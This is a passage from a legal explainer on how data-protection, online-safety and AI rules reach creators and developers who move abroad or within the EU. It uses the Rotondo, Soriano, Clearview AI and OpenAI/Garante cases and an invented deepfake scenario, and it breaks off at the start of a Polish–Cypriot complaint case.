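# Enforcing data-protection and AI rules when creators move between countries

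## What changes in law when a creator moves abroad?

Data-protection, online-safety and AI laws limit what people may do with other people's personal information and likenesses, and with AI systems. Many of these laws are national, while others apply across the European Union (EU). A creator is a person or firm that makes and publishes online content, with or without AI, and a developer is a person or firm that builds AI systems or models. Either can leave a country while their work remains available there. The move raises the question of whether the old country's law still applies, and the separate question of whether anyone can enforce it against them.

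In May 2023, Australia's online-safety regulator ordered Anthony Rotondo to remove sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images that falsely look authentic) of people living in Australia. He replied that he was not a resident and that the notice meant nothing to him (Longbottom, 2025, *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*). The Australian statute still covered him because the people in the images lived in Australia. The regulator sued in October, nine days after he arrived in the country on holiday.

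### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, describes three forms. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make law that applies to someone's conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear the case against them. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel, for example by searching a flat, emptying a bank account or making an arrest. Ryngaert (2019), in *Jurisdiction*, calls the three sequential, since a state that makes a rule will normally want people to follow it. When a creator moves abroad, a state may be able to complete only the earlier steps.

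The international rules on when a state may apply its law abroad still go back to the 1927 *Lotus* case. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over the collision. According to Kamminga, the judgment bars a state from exercising enforcement power on another state's territory unless a treaty or international custom permits it. To make laws about events abroad, or hear cases about them, a state needs only a sufficient connection with those events. The judges' own wording on lawmaking and court cases was looser, giving states "a wide measure of discretion". Kamminga doubts that this lets states legislate for the whole world until some rule forbids it, because states do not behave as though it does.

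This is why a law can apply to someone whom no authority can compel. The French parliament can legislate for a Frenchman in Dubai, and a French court can hear a case about what he did there, but French officers cannot search his Dubai flat without the consent of the United Arab Emirates. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for Europe's data protection authorities, stresses that the bar on acting abroad without the host state's consent covers official investigations as well as penalties. Citing the legal scholar Christopher Kuner, she adds that it holds even if the person under investigation agrees. Authorities can still act on anything the creator has left in their own territory, such as a house or a bank account.

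Kastlová quotes a warning from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, that unenforceable legislation "brings the law into disrepute". The scholar Dan Svantesson calls unenforceable claims of jurisdiction "bark jurisdiction", but he and Kuner both accept that such rules can still work by putting reputations at risk. That seems a fair defence when the creator is a company that could lose customers and business partners. It is much weaker when the creator is an individual whose paying customers come precisely for what the law forbids.

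### The GDPR, controllers and authorities

Much of what follows concerns the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It has applied since May 2018, and the UK keeps its own version. It governs the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything a person or firm can do with information about an identifiable individual, including collecting, storing, altering and publishing it.

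Most of the duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A controller can be a multinational or one person working alone. The GDPR doesn't cover individuals who process data for purely personal or household activities with no link to work or trade.

Data protection authorities are the independent public bodies that enforce the GDPR in each member state. They can investigate, order a controller to change its practices, and impose fines. Kastlová points out that the GDPR limits each authority's powers to its own member state's territory, so borders complicate enforcement even within the EU, not only when a creator moves to Dubai.

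### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties conduct to a country's law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists the factors international lawyers traditionally use: where the conduct happens, its effects, the nationality of the person who acts, the nationality of the victim, a threat to the state's own security, and a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may prosecute. Internet and AI statutes often use more specific facts. For example, *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act ties providers, who place AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally, to the EU in different ways.

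| Connecting factor | Example | After the creator moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's home or place of business | GDPR, for controllers with an establishment in the EU; AI Act, for deployers in the EU | Changes, unless part of the business stays behind |
| Creator's nationality | Criminal laws on certain serious offences that nationals commit abroad | Stays the same |
| People whom the service targets | GDPR, for foreign businesses that offer goods or services to people in the EU | Stays the same, unless the creator drops those customers |
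| Victim's home | Australia's Online Safety Act, for intimate images | Stays the same |
| Place of the effects | Competition law | Stays the same |
| Place where people use an AI system's output | AI Act, for providers and deployers outside the EU | Stays the same while people there go on using it |

Targeting requires more than a website that Europeans can open. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, it must be apparent that the business has customers in the EU in mind. Using a local currency or mentioning European users can be a sign of that. Laws also differ in how they connect a victim to a country. The traditional principle depends on the victim's nationality, the Australian statute depends on where the victim ordinarily lives, and the relevant part of the GDPR protects people who "are in the Union", whatever their nationality.

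Several countries' laws can also apply at once. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, has no rule for ranking competing claims by different countries. So a creator who emigrates will often be subject to the new country's law as well as the old one's.

### The effects doctrine

The most contested item on the list is the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its own territory. Kamminga traces it to a 1945 case against the Aluminum Company of America, in which a US federal court held that a state may impose liability even on people "not within its allegiance" for conduct abroad that has consequences at home. That was a competition case, and the doctrine still fits competition law best, because consumers elsewhere pay more when foreign firms fix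 prices among themselves. Germany, France and the EU have since relied on the doctrine too, including against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, though states have never agreed on its exact content.

Almost anything online has some effect almost everywhere, so the limits of the effects doctrine depend mainly on requiring that the effect be "substantial". Kastlová thinks that the GDPR's application to foreign businesses rests mainly on this doctrine, yet the GDPR can cover a business simply because it targets people in the EU, however slight the effect. She calls this reach "controversial at best", but also gives arguments for it. Other countries' privacy laws apply abroad in similar ways, which may point to a shared principle, and the GDPR's aim is to protect fundamental rights. Technology also lets people do from a distance what once required them to be present, so a law that applies to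 them abroad arguably regulates the same conduct as before.

The last of these arguments looks strongest where the harm falls on one identifiable person in one place, as with a sexual deepfake. It is weaker for a web shop that happens to keep a list of European email addresses. The dispute also matters in practice, because Kastlová expects foreign countries to be more willing to reject a claim they consider unreasonable.

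### Three kinds of move

*A person emigrates or travels.* Emigration changes the creator's home and also puts the creator outside the old country's physical reach. A trip only puts the creator out of reach, and only while it lasts. If someone who lives in Lyon spends a week in Dubai, French law applies to him as before, but French police cannot arrest him there. Travel can also bring a creator within a country's reach, as Rotondo found.

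Moving a company's registered office abroad may change little under the GDPR. An establishment means real activity through stable arrangements, and their legal form, such as a branch or subsidiary, is not decisive. A firm that moves its headquarters to Dubai but keeps a working sales office in Paris still has an establishment in the EU, so the GDPR applies to any processing the firm does in the context of that office's activities. Where a provider is based matters even less under the AI Act, which covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market.

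The law changes least when the creator stays at home and only the server, or the training of a model, moves abroad. The GDPR applies to processing in the context of an EU establishment "regardless of the actual place of the processing", in the words of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. A photographer in Lyon who rents a server in Singapore is still a controller in Lyon. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer who trains a model in Texas and sells it in Berlin therefore comes under the Act. One who trains a model in Berlin but never releases or uses it mostly does not, although the GDPR may still cover any personal data in the training set.

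Creators often combine these kinds of move, and the same rules may not apply to everything a person or firm does. The EDPB wants the GDPR's reach assessed separately for each processing activity, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Final Version of Guidelines on the GDPR's Territorial Scope* (2019). A creator who has moved abroad may be subject to the GDPR for a mailing list of French customers but not for other processing.

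### An invented case: Lyon, Dubai, Vienna

A man who makes videos for a living in Lyon moves to Dubai. There he uses an AI system to make a realistic sexual video of a real woman without her consent, and he publishes it on a website for paying subscribers. The woman, who lives in Vienna, finds out and wants to have the video removed, see the man punished, and receive compensation.

The answers may depend on where the subscribers live, whether the creator kept a business or any property in France, who made the AI system, and whether he ever comes back to Europe, so this report deliberately leaves those facts open.

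The case is invented but plausible. ISS Africa's *Transnational digital sexual abuse* describes a man, reportedly Russian, who allegedly secretly filmed sexual encounters with women in Ghana and Kenya and circulated the footage, some of it on a paid Telegram channel. The alleged conduct did not require AI. Both countries criminalize it, but Russia has no extradition treaty with either.

The Vienna woman's position raises these questions:

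- Does the GDPR still bind him? He sells to subscribers, so the household exception looks doubtful. But if he has no establishment left in the EU, the GDPR reaches him only where his processing relates to offering something to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. She is the subject of the video and not a customer.
- Which authority should take her complaint, the Austrian one or the French one, and would the answer change if he had moved to Dublin?
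- Do the EU's AI rules cover him? The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans the use of AI systems to make realistic sexual material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. He pressed the button in Dubai. Whether anyone "uses" the output in the EU when a subscriber in Graz watches it is less obvious than it sounds, and the maker of the AI system may have duties of its own.
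- If an authority fines him and he ignores the letter, can it collect anything in Dubai?
- And if nobody can reach him, can someone at least reach the video, through the website's host, a search engine or the company that handles his subscribers' payments?

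## Does the GDPR still apply after a creator leaves the EU?

A creator who leaves the EU may remain subject to the GDPR, though usually for fewer of their activities. Article 2 defines the kinds of processing that the Regulation covers, and Article 3 defines the connection with the EU that the processing must have. Judges apply Article 2 first, and processing that it excludes stays outside the Regulation whatever its connection with the EU, as the Upper Tribunal explained in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British appeal decision on the GDPR and its UK version.

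Article 3 contains three tests, and processing has to meet only one of them. CMS Law-Now's *Clarifying the territorial reach of the GDPR in data protection litigation* (2021) reprints the wording, which comes to this:

- The establishment test, in Article 3(1), covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing itself happens.
- The offering test, in Article 3(2)(a), is for businesses with no establishment in the EU. It covers their processing of data about people who are in the EU, if the processing relates to offering goods or services, free or paid, "to such data subjects in the Union".
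- The monitoring test, in Article 3(2)(b), is for the same businesses. It covers their processing of data about people in the EU if it relates to monitoring those people's behaviour there.

All three apply to controllers and also to processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf, such as a mailing-list service.

### Private life and open publication

The household exemption in Article 2 excludes purely personal processing by individuals. According to the GDPR's recitals, it can cover letters, address books and some social networking. The exemption does not depend on where anyone lives, so a family photo album is exempt in both Lyon and Dubai.

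Open publication falls outside the exemption under a 2003 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Bodil Lindqvist had put up non-commercial web pages about her colleagues in a Swedish parish. Ruling on the equivalent exemption in the GDPR's predecessor, the court held that it covered only activities within people's private or family life, which clearly did not include publishing on the internet for an indefinite number of readers. The court has since held that the exceptions in Article 2 of the GDPR "must be interpreted strictly".

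A paywall probably makes no difference, since anyone who pays can get past it. The exemption more plausibly applies to someone who makes a deepfake and shows it to two friends in a private chat. That may well be a crime, but the GDPR might not cover it.

### A business that stays behind

If the man from Lyon keeps a studio there, where an editor cuts his videos and answers subscribers, the GDPR still covers that work, as it did for the firm that kept its Paris sales office. The establishment test doesn't require the people in the videos to be in the EU.

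It is less clear how small a presence he can keep in the EU and still meet the test. Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* explains that having one employee in the EU is not enough, because the processing must also be connected with activities there. A flat in Lyon that he rents out would presumably not count either, because it has nothing to do with making or selling videos, though it might help an authority collect a fine.

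### What the creator did before leaving

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019) treat each processing activity separately, so the GDPR still applies to processing a creator carried out before leaving the EU. If he made and uploaded a video while running his business in Lyon, the GDPR covered that processing, and the person in the video can still complain about it after he has left.

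For the GDPR to apply to what he does in Dubai, that activity must itself meet one of the three tests. Storing and publishing count as processing, so a video that stays online involves new processing every day. The GDPR could therefore cover the upload and the first months online, then stop covering the same video on the same website once he has closed his French business.

Brexit offers a parallel. When the UK's data protection authority took action against the American company Clearview AI, it applied the EU's GDPR to processing before 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 and the UK's own version to processing after that. In that case the law changed while the company stayed in place, but dividing the processing by date should work just as well when the creator moves. The person complaining may then need to know when the creator closed the business as well as when he left the EU.

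### Offering videos to people in the EU

A creator with no base left in the EU can still meet the offering test by selling to people there. The targeting has to be intentional, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019) notes. One of the EDPB's examples is a Brazilian company that sells food ingredients and recipes online, advertises to people in the EU and delivers to France, Spain and Portugal. A video channel with prices in euros and advertising aimed at French viewers looks similar. Using French would be weaker evidence on its own, because people outside the EU, in cities such as Montreal and Dakar, also speak it.

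The customers must be in the EU when the creator makes the offer. They do not have to pay, so offering free videos can be enough for the GDPR to apply.

All this protects the customers. If the man in Dubai has a subscriber in Graz, the GDPR plainly covers what he does with that subscriber's name, card details and viewing history. It is harder to tell whether the GDPR protects the people he makes videos about, who may never have heard of his website.

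### "Such data subjects" and the Soriano case

The offering test can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, "such data subjects" means the people whose data are being processed, so the creator must be offering something to those same people. On the broad reading, the phrase means people in the EU in general. It would then be enough that the woman in Vienna is in the EU and that the processing of her data relates to an offer to somebody else there.

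Under the EDPB's Guidelines, processing data about an individual in the EU is not enough by itself for the GDPR to apply. The business must also target "individuals in the EU", but the Guidelines do not settle whether the individuals it targets must be the same ones whose data it processes.

The best-known case is *Soriano v Forensic News*. Walter Soriano, a British and Israeli citizen living in the UK, sued a Californian news website and its journalists over unflattering articles and social media posts. All the defendants were in the United States, so he needed the court's permission to serve his claim abroad. To get it, he only had to show a real, rather than fanciful, prospect of success. He relied on all three tests. According to GAVC Law's *Soriano's successful appeal on the GDPR jurisdictional gateway* (2022), he argued that the website offered services to readers in the UK, whether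 or not they paid, and that it placed cookies on their devices.

In the High Court in 2021, Mr Justice Jay refused permission for Soriano's data-protection claim against Forensic News. The website's lack of employees or representatives in the UK counted against Soriano, though its lack of a British branch was not decisive, the law firm Wiggin reported. The website could ship merchandise to British customers, but Jay held that this was unrelated to its core activity, journalism, and that the articles themselves were not directed at British readers, according to Arthur Cox's *Reach of the GDPR*. He rejected the monitoring argument for similar reasons.

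The Court of Appeal reversed him that December. It held that the reporting was arguably related to an offer of journalism to people in the EU, which was still treated as including the UK for this claim. According to *Landmark GDPR appeal allowed in Soriano v Forensic News LLC & ors*, by the barristers' chambers 5RB, even minimal commercial activity in the UK, such as offering subscriptions, may therefore be enough for an arguable case. 5RB expected far-reaching consequences for American media companies.

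This judgment gives the broad reading only limited support. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the judgment, said that the wording could also support the narrow reading, but he adopted the broad one because "the case has never been argued on that basis", meaning the narrow basis. The broad reading was therefore an unchallenged assumption, made at a stage where Soriano only needed an arguable claim. Wiggin noted that Warby thought the issues needed a definitive ruling and that the court should invite the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection authority, to consider helping with it. The Upper Tribunal later cited the same passage as an example of giving the offering test an expansive meaning, which seems to give the passage too much weight. An English judgment also does not bind a court in Austria or France.

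There are good arguments for both readings. The narrow reading fits the grammar at least as well, and without it a newspaper in Ohio with a few subscribers in Berlin could come under the GDPR for what it writes about anyone in Europe, subject to any exemptions for journalism. The broad reading fits the GDPR's purpose better. Under the narrow one, the GDPR would protect the people who buy a deepfake video but not the woman shown in it. The broad reading also looks more natural where a creator sells someone's likeness, because the product on offer is the deepfake itself, not merchandise as in *Soriano*.

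### Can research for a video count as monitoring?

Someone who fails the offering test may still meet the monitoring test. The EDPB's examples of monitoring include behavioural advertising, CCTV and tracking people online with cookies. It does not count every online collection or analysis of data about people in the EU as monitoring. It thinks monitoring implies that the controller has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing information about someone's behaviour, so any later profiling is important.

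In *Soriano*, Warby thought it artificial to call publishing an article a form of monitoring, but he was more receptive to the idea that the research could be. Someone who uses the internet to gather information about what a person does in the EU, then analyses and arranges it for an article, might be monitoring that person, and publishing the article would be related to the monitoring. On this view, the GDPR is more likely to apply to a gossip channel that follows a Viennese singer from restaurant to restaurant than to a comedian who makes one joke about her.

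The leading dispute about how far monitoring extends concerns a firm that built a vast archive of faces.

### The Clearview AI litigation

Clearview AI, incorporated in Delaware, copies photographs of people from the open internet. Its software turns each face into a long list of numbers and places similar faces close together in a database. The company also keeps details such as the address of the web page and the name on a linked social media profile. A client, typically a police force, uploads a picture and receives up to 120 similar photographs. By October 2022 the database held an estimated 20 billion or more images and was growing by about 75 million a day.

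In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800. He also ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data from the internet and to delete what it already had, according to Wiggin's *The Upper Tribunal hands down judgment in The Information Commissioner v Clearview*. Several EU authorities have fined Clearview too. The company had no office in the UK. Some British clients ran 721 searches while trying the service between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine its clients were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

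Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered jurisdiction first and ruled in October 2023. The tribunal found that Clearview did not itself monitor anyone's behaviour, but that its processing met the monitoring test because it was so closely connected with its clients' monitoring. Clearview still won, because the tribunal held that Article 2 excluded the processing. Its clients used the service for law enforcement and national security, which the tribunal held were outside the scope of EU law.

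The Commissioner appealed, and on 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled in his favour. Disagreeing with the lower tribunal, they held that Article 2's exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law covers only matters that the EU's member states have kept for themselves, such as their own national security. Foreign states are instead beyond the GDPR because international law stops one state from regulating another. The judges knew of no authority extending that protection to a private company that sells its services to a foreign state.

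The judges also held that Clearview itself monitored people. The company had argued that monitoring requires some kind of watching, and that none of its staff could see the data. They accepted an example from the Commissioner's lawyers: a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby monitors the people who pass through, even if nobody ever plays the recording, because the hotel makes it so that someone can look at it if the need arises. Monitoring can therefore consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later profiling, including profiling by someone else.

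The evidence included about ninety pages that Clearview had gathered on one man. They showed him drinking, performing music, sitting at the wheel of a car, carrying a handgun, and with the same child at different times. They also included more than one police mugshot. Clearview's database held all of this, available to clients, before anyone searched for him.

The judges also confirmed, in case they were wrong about Clearview's own monitoring, that a company can meet the test if its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words, but argued that courts should choose the reading with the least effect abroad, out of respect for other states and for legal certainty. The judges replied that the EU had expressly written this provision to apply abroad, so they should give it its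 natural meaning.

The reasoning has a weak spot. The judges accepted that neither *Soriano* nor the EDPB's Guidelines support treating the mere gathering of information about behaviour as monitoring, and they stressed that Clearview also analyses and sorts what it gathers. But the camera in the hotel lobby only gathers information. If that counts as monitoring, it does so almost entirely because of the hoped-for future use, and almost any organised archive of people could qualify.

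The Commissioner won on three of his four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). He lost the fourth, which concerned the British trial, because he had not pursued the point properly in the lower tribunal. The judges sent the case back for a ruling on whether Clearview broke the law, which no tribunal has yet decided.

In December 2025, before that could happen, Clearview obtained permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three grounds, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner:

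1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
2. If it does not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its clients?
3. If it does, does the processing nevertheless escape the UK GDPR because it forms part of a service to foreign states?

If the court decides that Clearview monitors people, the appeal fails and the court does not need to answer the other questions. If it decides that Clearview neither monitors people nor does anything related to its clients' monitoring, Clearview wins without needing the argument about foreign states. Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No report of a judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

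The outcome matters beyond facial recognition services. If the Upper Tribunal's view is upheld, a creator in Dubai who keeps organized files on Europeans for future exposés could count as monitoring them even before publishing anything. The effect on AI training is harder to predict, because a developer who scrapes faces to train an image generator collects data as automatically as Clearview does, but not obviously with a view to profiling anyone.

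### Working for someone else's customers

A creator or developer who moves abroad may also work for clients in the EU. On 11 December 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the Israeli company Mobius Solutions €1 million. Mobius, which trades as Optimove, had run personalised advertising campaigns for the music streaming service Deezer. In November 2022 Deezer told the CNIL that its users' data had appeared on the dark web and that its former processor was involved, according to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025). The breach affected 46.9 million people, 9.8 million of them in France, as reported in PPC Land's *French regulator fines Israeli marketing platform €1M for processor violations*.

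According to *Data breach*, the EDPB's summary of the decision, the fine was for breaking rules that bind processors directly, including the duty to keep records of processing. So a foreign processor cannot assume that the authorities will hold only its European client responsible. Under the EDPB's Guidelines, the GDPR also applies to a foreign processor if its work is related to its client's targeting of people in the EU. In their recipe example, it covers a second Brazilian company, which uses past orders to design special offers for the French, Spanish and Portuguese customers. A freelancer who moves from Lyon to Dubai and keeps managing a French firm's mailing list is in much the same position.

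### Does Article 3(2) claim too much?

The offering and monitoring tests both apply to businesses with no establishment in the EU, and some lawyers doubt that international law allows this. Kastlová objects that the tests require targeting but not the substantial effect required under the effects doctrine. She finds nothing in the EDPB's Guidelines that resolves this problem.

The other traditional grounds do not fit much better. The GDPR protects anyone in the EU, so it can't rest on the victim's nationality. The principle that lets a state act against threats from abroad has traditionally protected states, not individuals, although some scholars would interpret it more broadly. Kastlová also cites the international lawyer Ian Brownlie's view that if a law exceeds lawful limits, enforcing it is also unlawful.

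Clearview shows how far targeting and effects can diverge. The First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that the database contained people in the UK. The monitoring test covers the company even though the tribunal also thought a foreign police force investigating crimes in its own country was less likely to find one of those people in its results.

In 2016 the European Commission defended the GDPR's broad reach on economic grounds, telling the European Parliament that foreign companies targeting consumers in the EU should follow the same rules as European ones. Otherwise a firm could undercut its competitors by leaving the EU and continuing to sell there. This seems a strong argument for the offering test, because a business that chooses European customers can foresee that European law will apply. It is weaker for the monitoring test, because the people whose data are at issue may not be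 anyone's customers. A better defence of that test is that monitoring intrudes on people where they live, however far away the computer is.

Christopher Kuner, whom Kastlová quotes, concludes that Article 3(2) of the GDPR serves more to warn foreign businesses than to threaten them with likely enforcement. In 2002, under the GDPR's predecessor, EU data protection authorities recommended applying European law to foreign websites only where this was necessary, sensible and reasonably enforceable. Kastlová objects that this advice leaves each authority to judge what it can enforce, which the legislator should have considered first.

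Article 3(2) may also be too narrow. *Google v CNIL*, a 2019 case before the EU's Court of Justice, was about removing links from search results. The court said that when internet users worldwide can find links to information about someone whose life is centred in the EU, the effects on that person are likely to be "immediate and substantial". It thought this enough to justify EU legislation with worldwide effect, but found that the EU had not chosen to legislate that widely on search results. A sexual deepfake of a woman in Vienna would surely have such effects on her, even if every subscriber lived in Texas. Under the effects doctrine, the EU could claim jurisdiction over the man who made it, but Article 3(2) as it stands may not do so.

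### What this means for the woman in Vienna

The household exemption will not apply to the man in Dubai because he publishes for money. The GDPR may still cover the video after his move, depending on facts that the example does not include.

| Facts after the move | Test | Does the GDPR cover the video? |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps a studio in Lyon that produces or sells the videos | Establishment | Very probably |
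| He has no base in the EU but sells to people there | Offering | Yes on the broad reading of "such data subjects", no on the narrow one |
| He has no base in the EU and sells only elsewhere | Offering | No |
| He also researches her life in Vienna and publishes what he finds | Monitoring | Arguably |

The video alone does not fit the monitoring test well. He may have gone through hundreds of her photographs to make it, but he wanted her face and body, not to predict or analyse what she does. The test also requires behaviour that takes place in the EU, and the behaviour in the video never took place. A lawyer could argue from the Clearview decision that an orderly collection of her photographs is monitoring if it reveals enough about her life. That would stretch even the Upper Tribunal's definition, unless he kept the collection for profiling.

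Her GDPR case is therefore strongest if he left something behind in Lyon or made the video before he closed his business there. If he did neither, she needs him to have customers in the EU and an authority or court to accept the broad reading of the offering test. She may not be able to identify those customers, because he holds the list. Prices in euros or advertisements aimed at European viewers would be easier to prove.

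## Who is in charge when a creator moves within the EU?

A creator who moves from Lyon to Dublin remains subject to the GDPR, which applies in both cities. But the move can change which data protection authority leads a case against the creator, and which country's law covers matters the GDPR leaves open.

### How the lead authority is chosen

The GDPR gives a business established in the EU a single lead authority for its cross-border processing, a system known as the one-stop shop. Without it, a creator with viewers across the EU could face 27 separate investigations into the same video, one in each member state. The lead is the authority of the member state where the business has its main or only establishment. Processing is cross-border if it involves establishments in more than one member state, or if the business has a single establishment but the processing is likely to substantially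 affect people in more than one member state.

The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, which it has to send to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the EDPB settles disputes that the authorities cannot resolve themselves.

According to RPC's *EDPB adopts opinion on “main establishment” of a controller in the EU* (2024), the main establishment must be a place in the EU that decides why and how the business processes personal data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. A registered office alone is not enough, so a creator who registers a company in Dublin but decides everything at home in Lyon would struggle to claim the Irish authority as lead.

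A business with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority. It must deal with the authority of every member state where it operates, through its representative, the contact a foreign business must appoint in the EU.

The woman in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority in any case. If the man still ran his business from Lyon, the French authority would normally lead and the Austrian one would pass her complaint on. An exception covers complaints that substantially affect people in only one member state, so if she is the only person affected, the Austrian authority might be able to deal with the complaint itself, unless the French one chose to take it over. If he had moved the business to Dublin, the Irish authority would replace the French one. If he had moved it to Dubai and kept no part of it in the EU, there would be no lead authority.

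### Moving while a case is open

The GDPR has no rule for a main establishment that moves in the middle of a case. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. In the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), the answer was the last of these, so the lead can change at any time until an authority makes a final decision. The consequences depend on the move:

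- If the main establishment moves to another member state, the authority there becomes the lead and takes over the open case.
- If a business sets up its first establishment in the EU, the authorities that were investigating it separately hand their cases to the new lead.
- If the establishment closes or leaves the EU, the one-stop shop ends and each authority concerned regains full jurisdiction.

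Whatever the old authority did before the change remains valid, and the new authority can use the evidence the old one gathered. If the old authority still has an interest in the case, for example because people in its country are affected, it can object to the new lead authority's draft decision.

The EDPB gave practical reasons for choosing such a late moment. An authority can enforce its decision more easily against a business on its own territory. The date of a final decision is also easy to establish, so it is less likely that two authorities will claim the lead or that none will.

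A creator who expects to lose in France can move to a country with a slower or friendlier authority. The EDPB says the business must prove its move is real and lasting, and authorities should check. This should catch companies that exist only on paper, but it does much less to stop genuine moves made for tactical reasons, which are easy for someone who works alone with a laptop.

If the man in Lyon left the EU for Dubai while the French authority was investigating him, the Austrian authority could decide the woman's complaint without waiting for a French draft. But he would then be beyond its enforcement powers.

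### OpenAI and the Italian fine

The American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April.

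OpenAI reported the bug only to the Irish authority, expecting it to tell the others, but did not set up its Irish subsidiary until the next day. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali held that because OpenAI had no EU establishment when it reported the bug, it should have notified the authority of every member state where people were affected, including Italy, where there were 440.

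The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. In response, the Garante kept the violations it considered finished before that date and sent the continuing ones to the Irish authority.

| Issue | How the Garante classified it | Who was to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting the bug to Italy | Finished in March 2023 | Italy |
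| Not identifying a legal basis for training before the launch | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Italy |
| Whether the legal basis OpenAI later chose was valid | Continuing | Ireland |
| Inaccurate answers about people | Continuing | Ireland |

The Garante also kept its findings on the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and an information campaign that OpenAI had not agreed with the regulator in advance. The middle two rows of the table show how fine the distinction was. Both concern OpenAI's right to train its models on personal data, but the Garante kept one question while the other went to the Irish regulator.

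For the part of the case it kept, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It made the decision in November 2024 and published it on 20 December. The fine was 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025).

OpenAI went to court in Rome, and in March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had stopped being the competent authority before making it. The judge accepted that the Garante could open the case, but held that it should have handed over the whole case once Ireland recognised the subsidiary. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

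Much of the argument was about the word "mainly". The EDPB wrote in its 2019 opinion that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The Garante took this to mean that cases about finished violations stay with the original authority. The judge thought "mainly" implied the opposite, since it leaves room for other violations. Continuing ones come up more often simply because a business has more time to move while they last. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the substance of each violation before it knew who could decide the case. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

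Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the Roman court's reasoning unpersuasive. They argue that a lead authority gets its competence from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. In that case, nobody could punish the violations at ChatGPT's launch. They also worry about what other companies will do. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of these investigations by setting one up shortly before the first fine.

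The objection about Ireland has merit, because the judge never explained where Ireland's power over the earlier conduct would come from. The complaint that she erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations "without examining it" is less fair, since she gave several reasons for rejecting it, though she did not classify the individual violations. The EDPB also wrote that "every pending proceeding" goes to the new lead authority and continues there, which makes little sense if that authority can't decide it. A company that opens an office in Ireland gains time and a different regulator if Ireland can rule on the earlier conduct, but escapes liability for everything it finished doing before the office opened if Ireland can't. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this question for all member states.

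Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared the day after the ruling, when the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons and an appeal was still possible. At that point, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

The temporary ban had achieved more. Within weeks OpenAI published information about how it trained its models, let people object to the use of their data and asked new users for their date of birth. An authority that is not the lead can still adopt provisional measures in urgent cases. A quick order of that kind, if the man obeyed it, would probably help the woman in Vienna more than a fine several years later.

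### A Polish complaint in Cyprus

OpenAI at least answered its letters. A case that went from Poland to Cyprus shows what can happen when a small website does not. A man complained to the Polish authority about a site where people report nuisance phone calls. Users had posted his name, home address and workplace there, and he could not get the posts deleted. The decision of Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (2025) records these steps:

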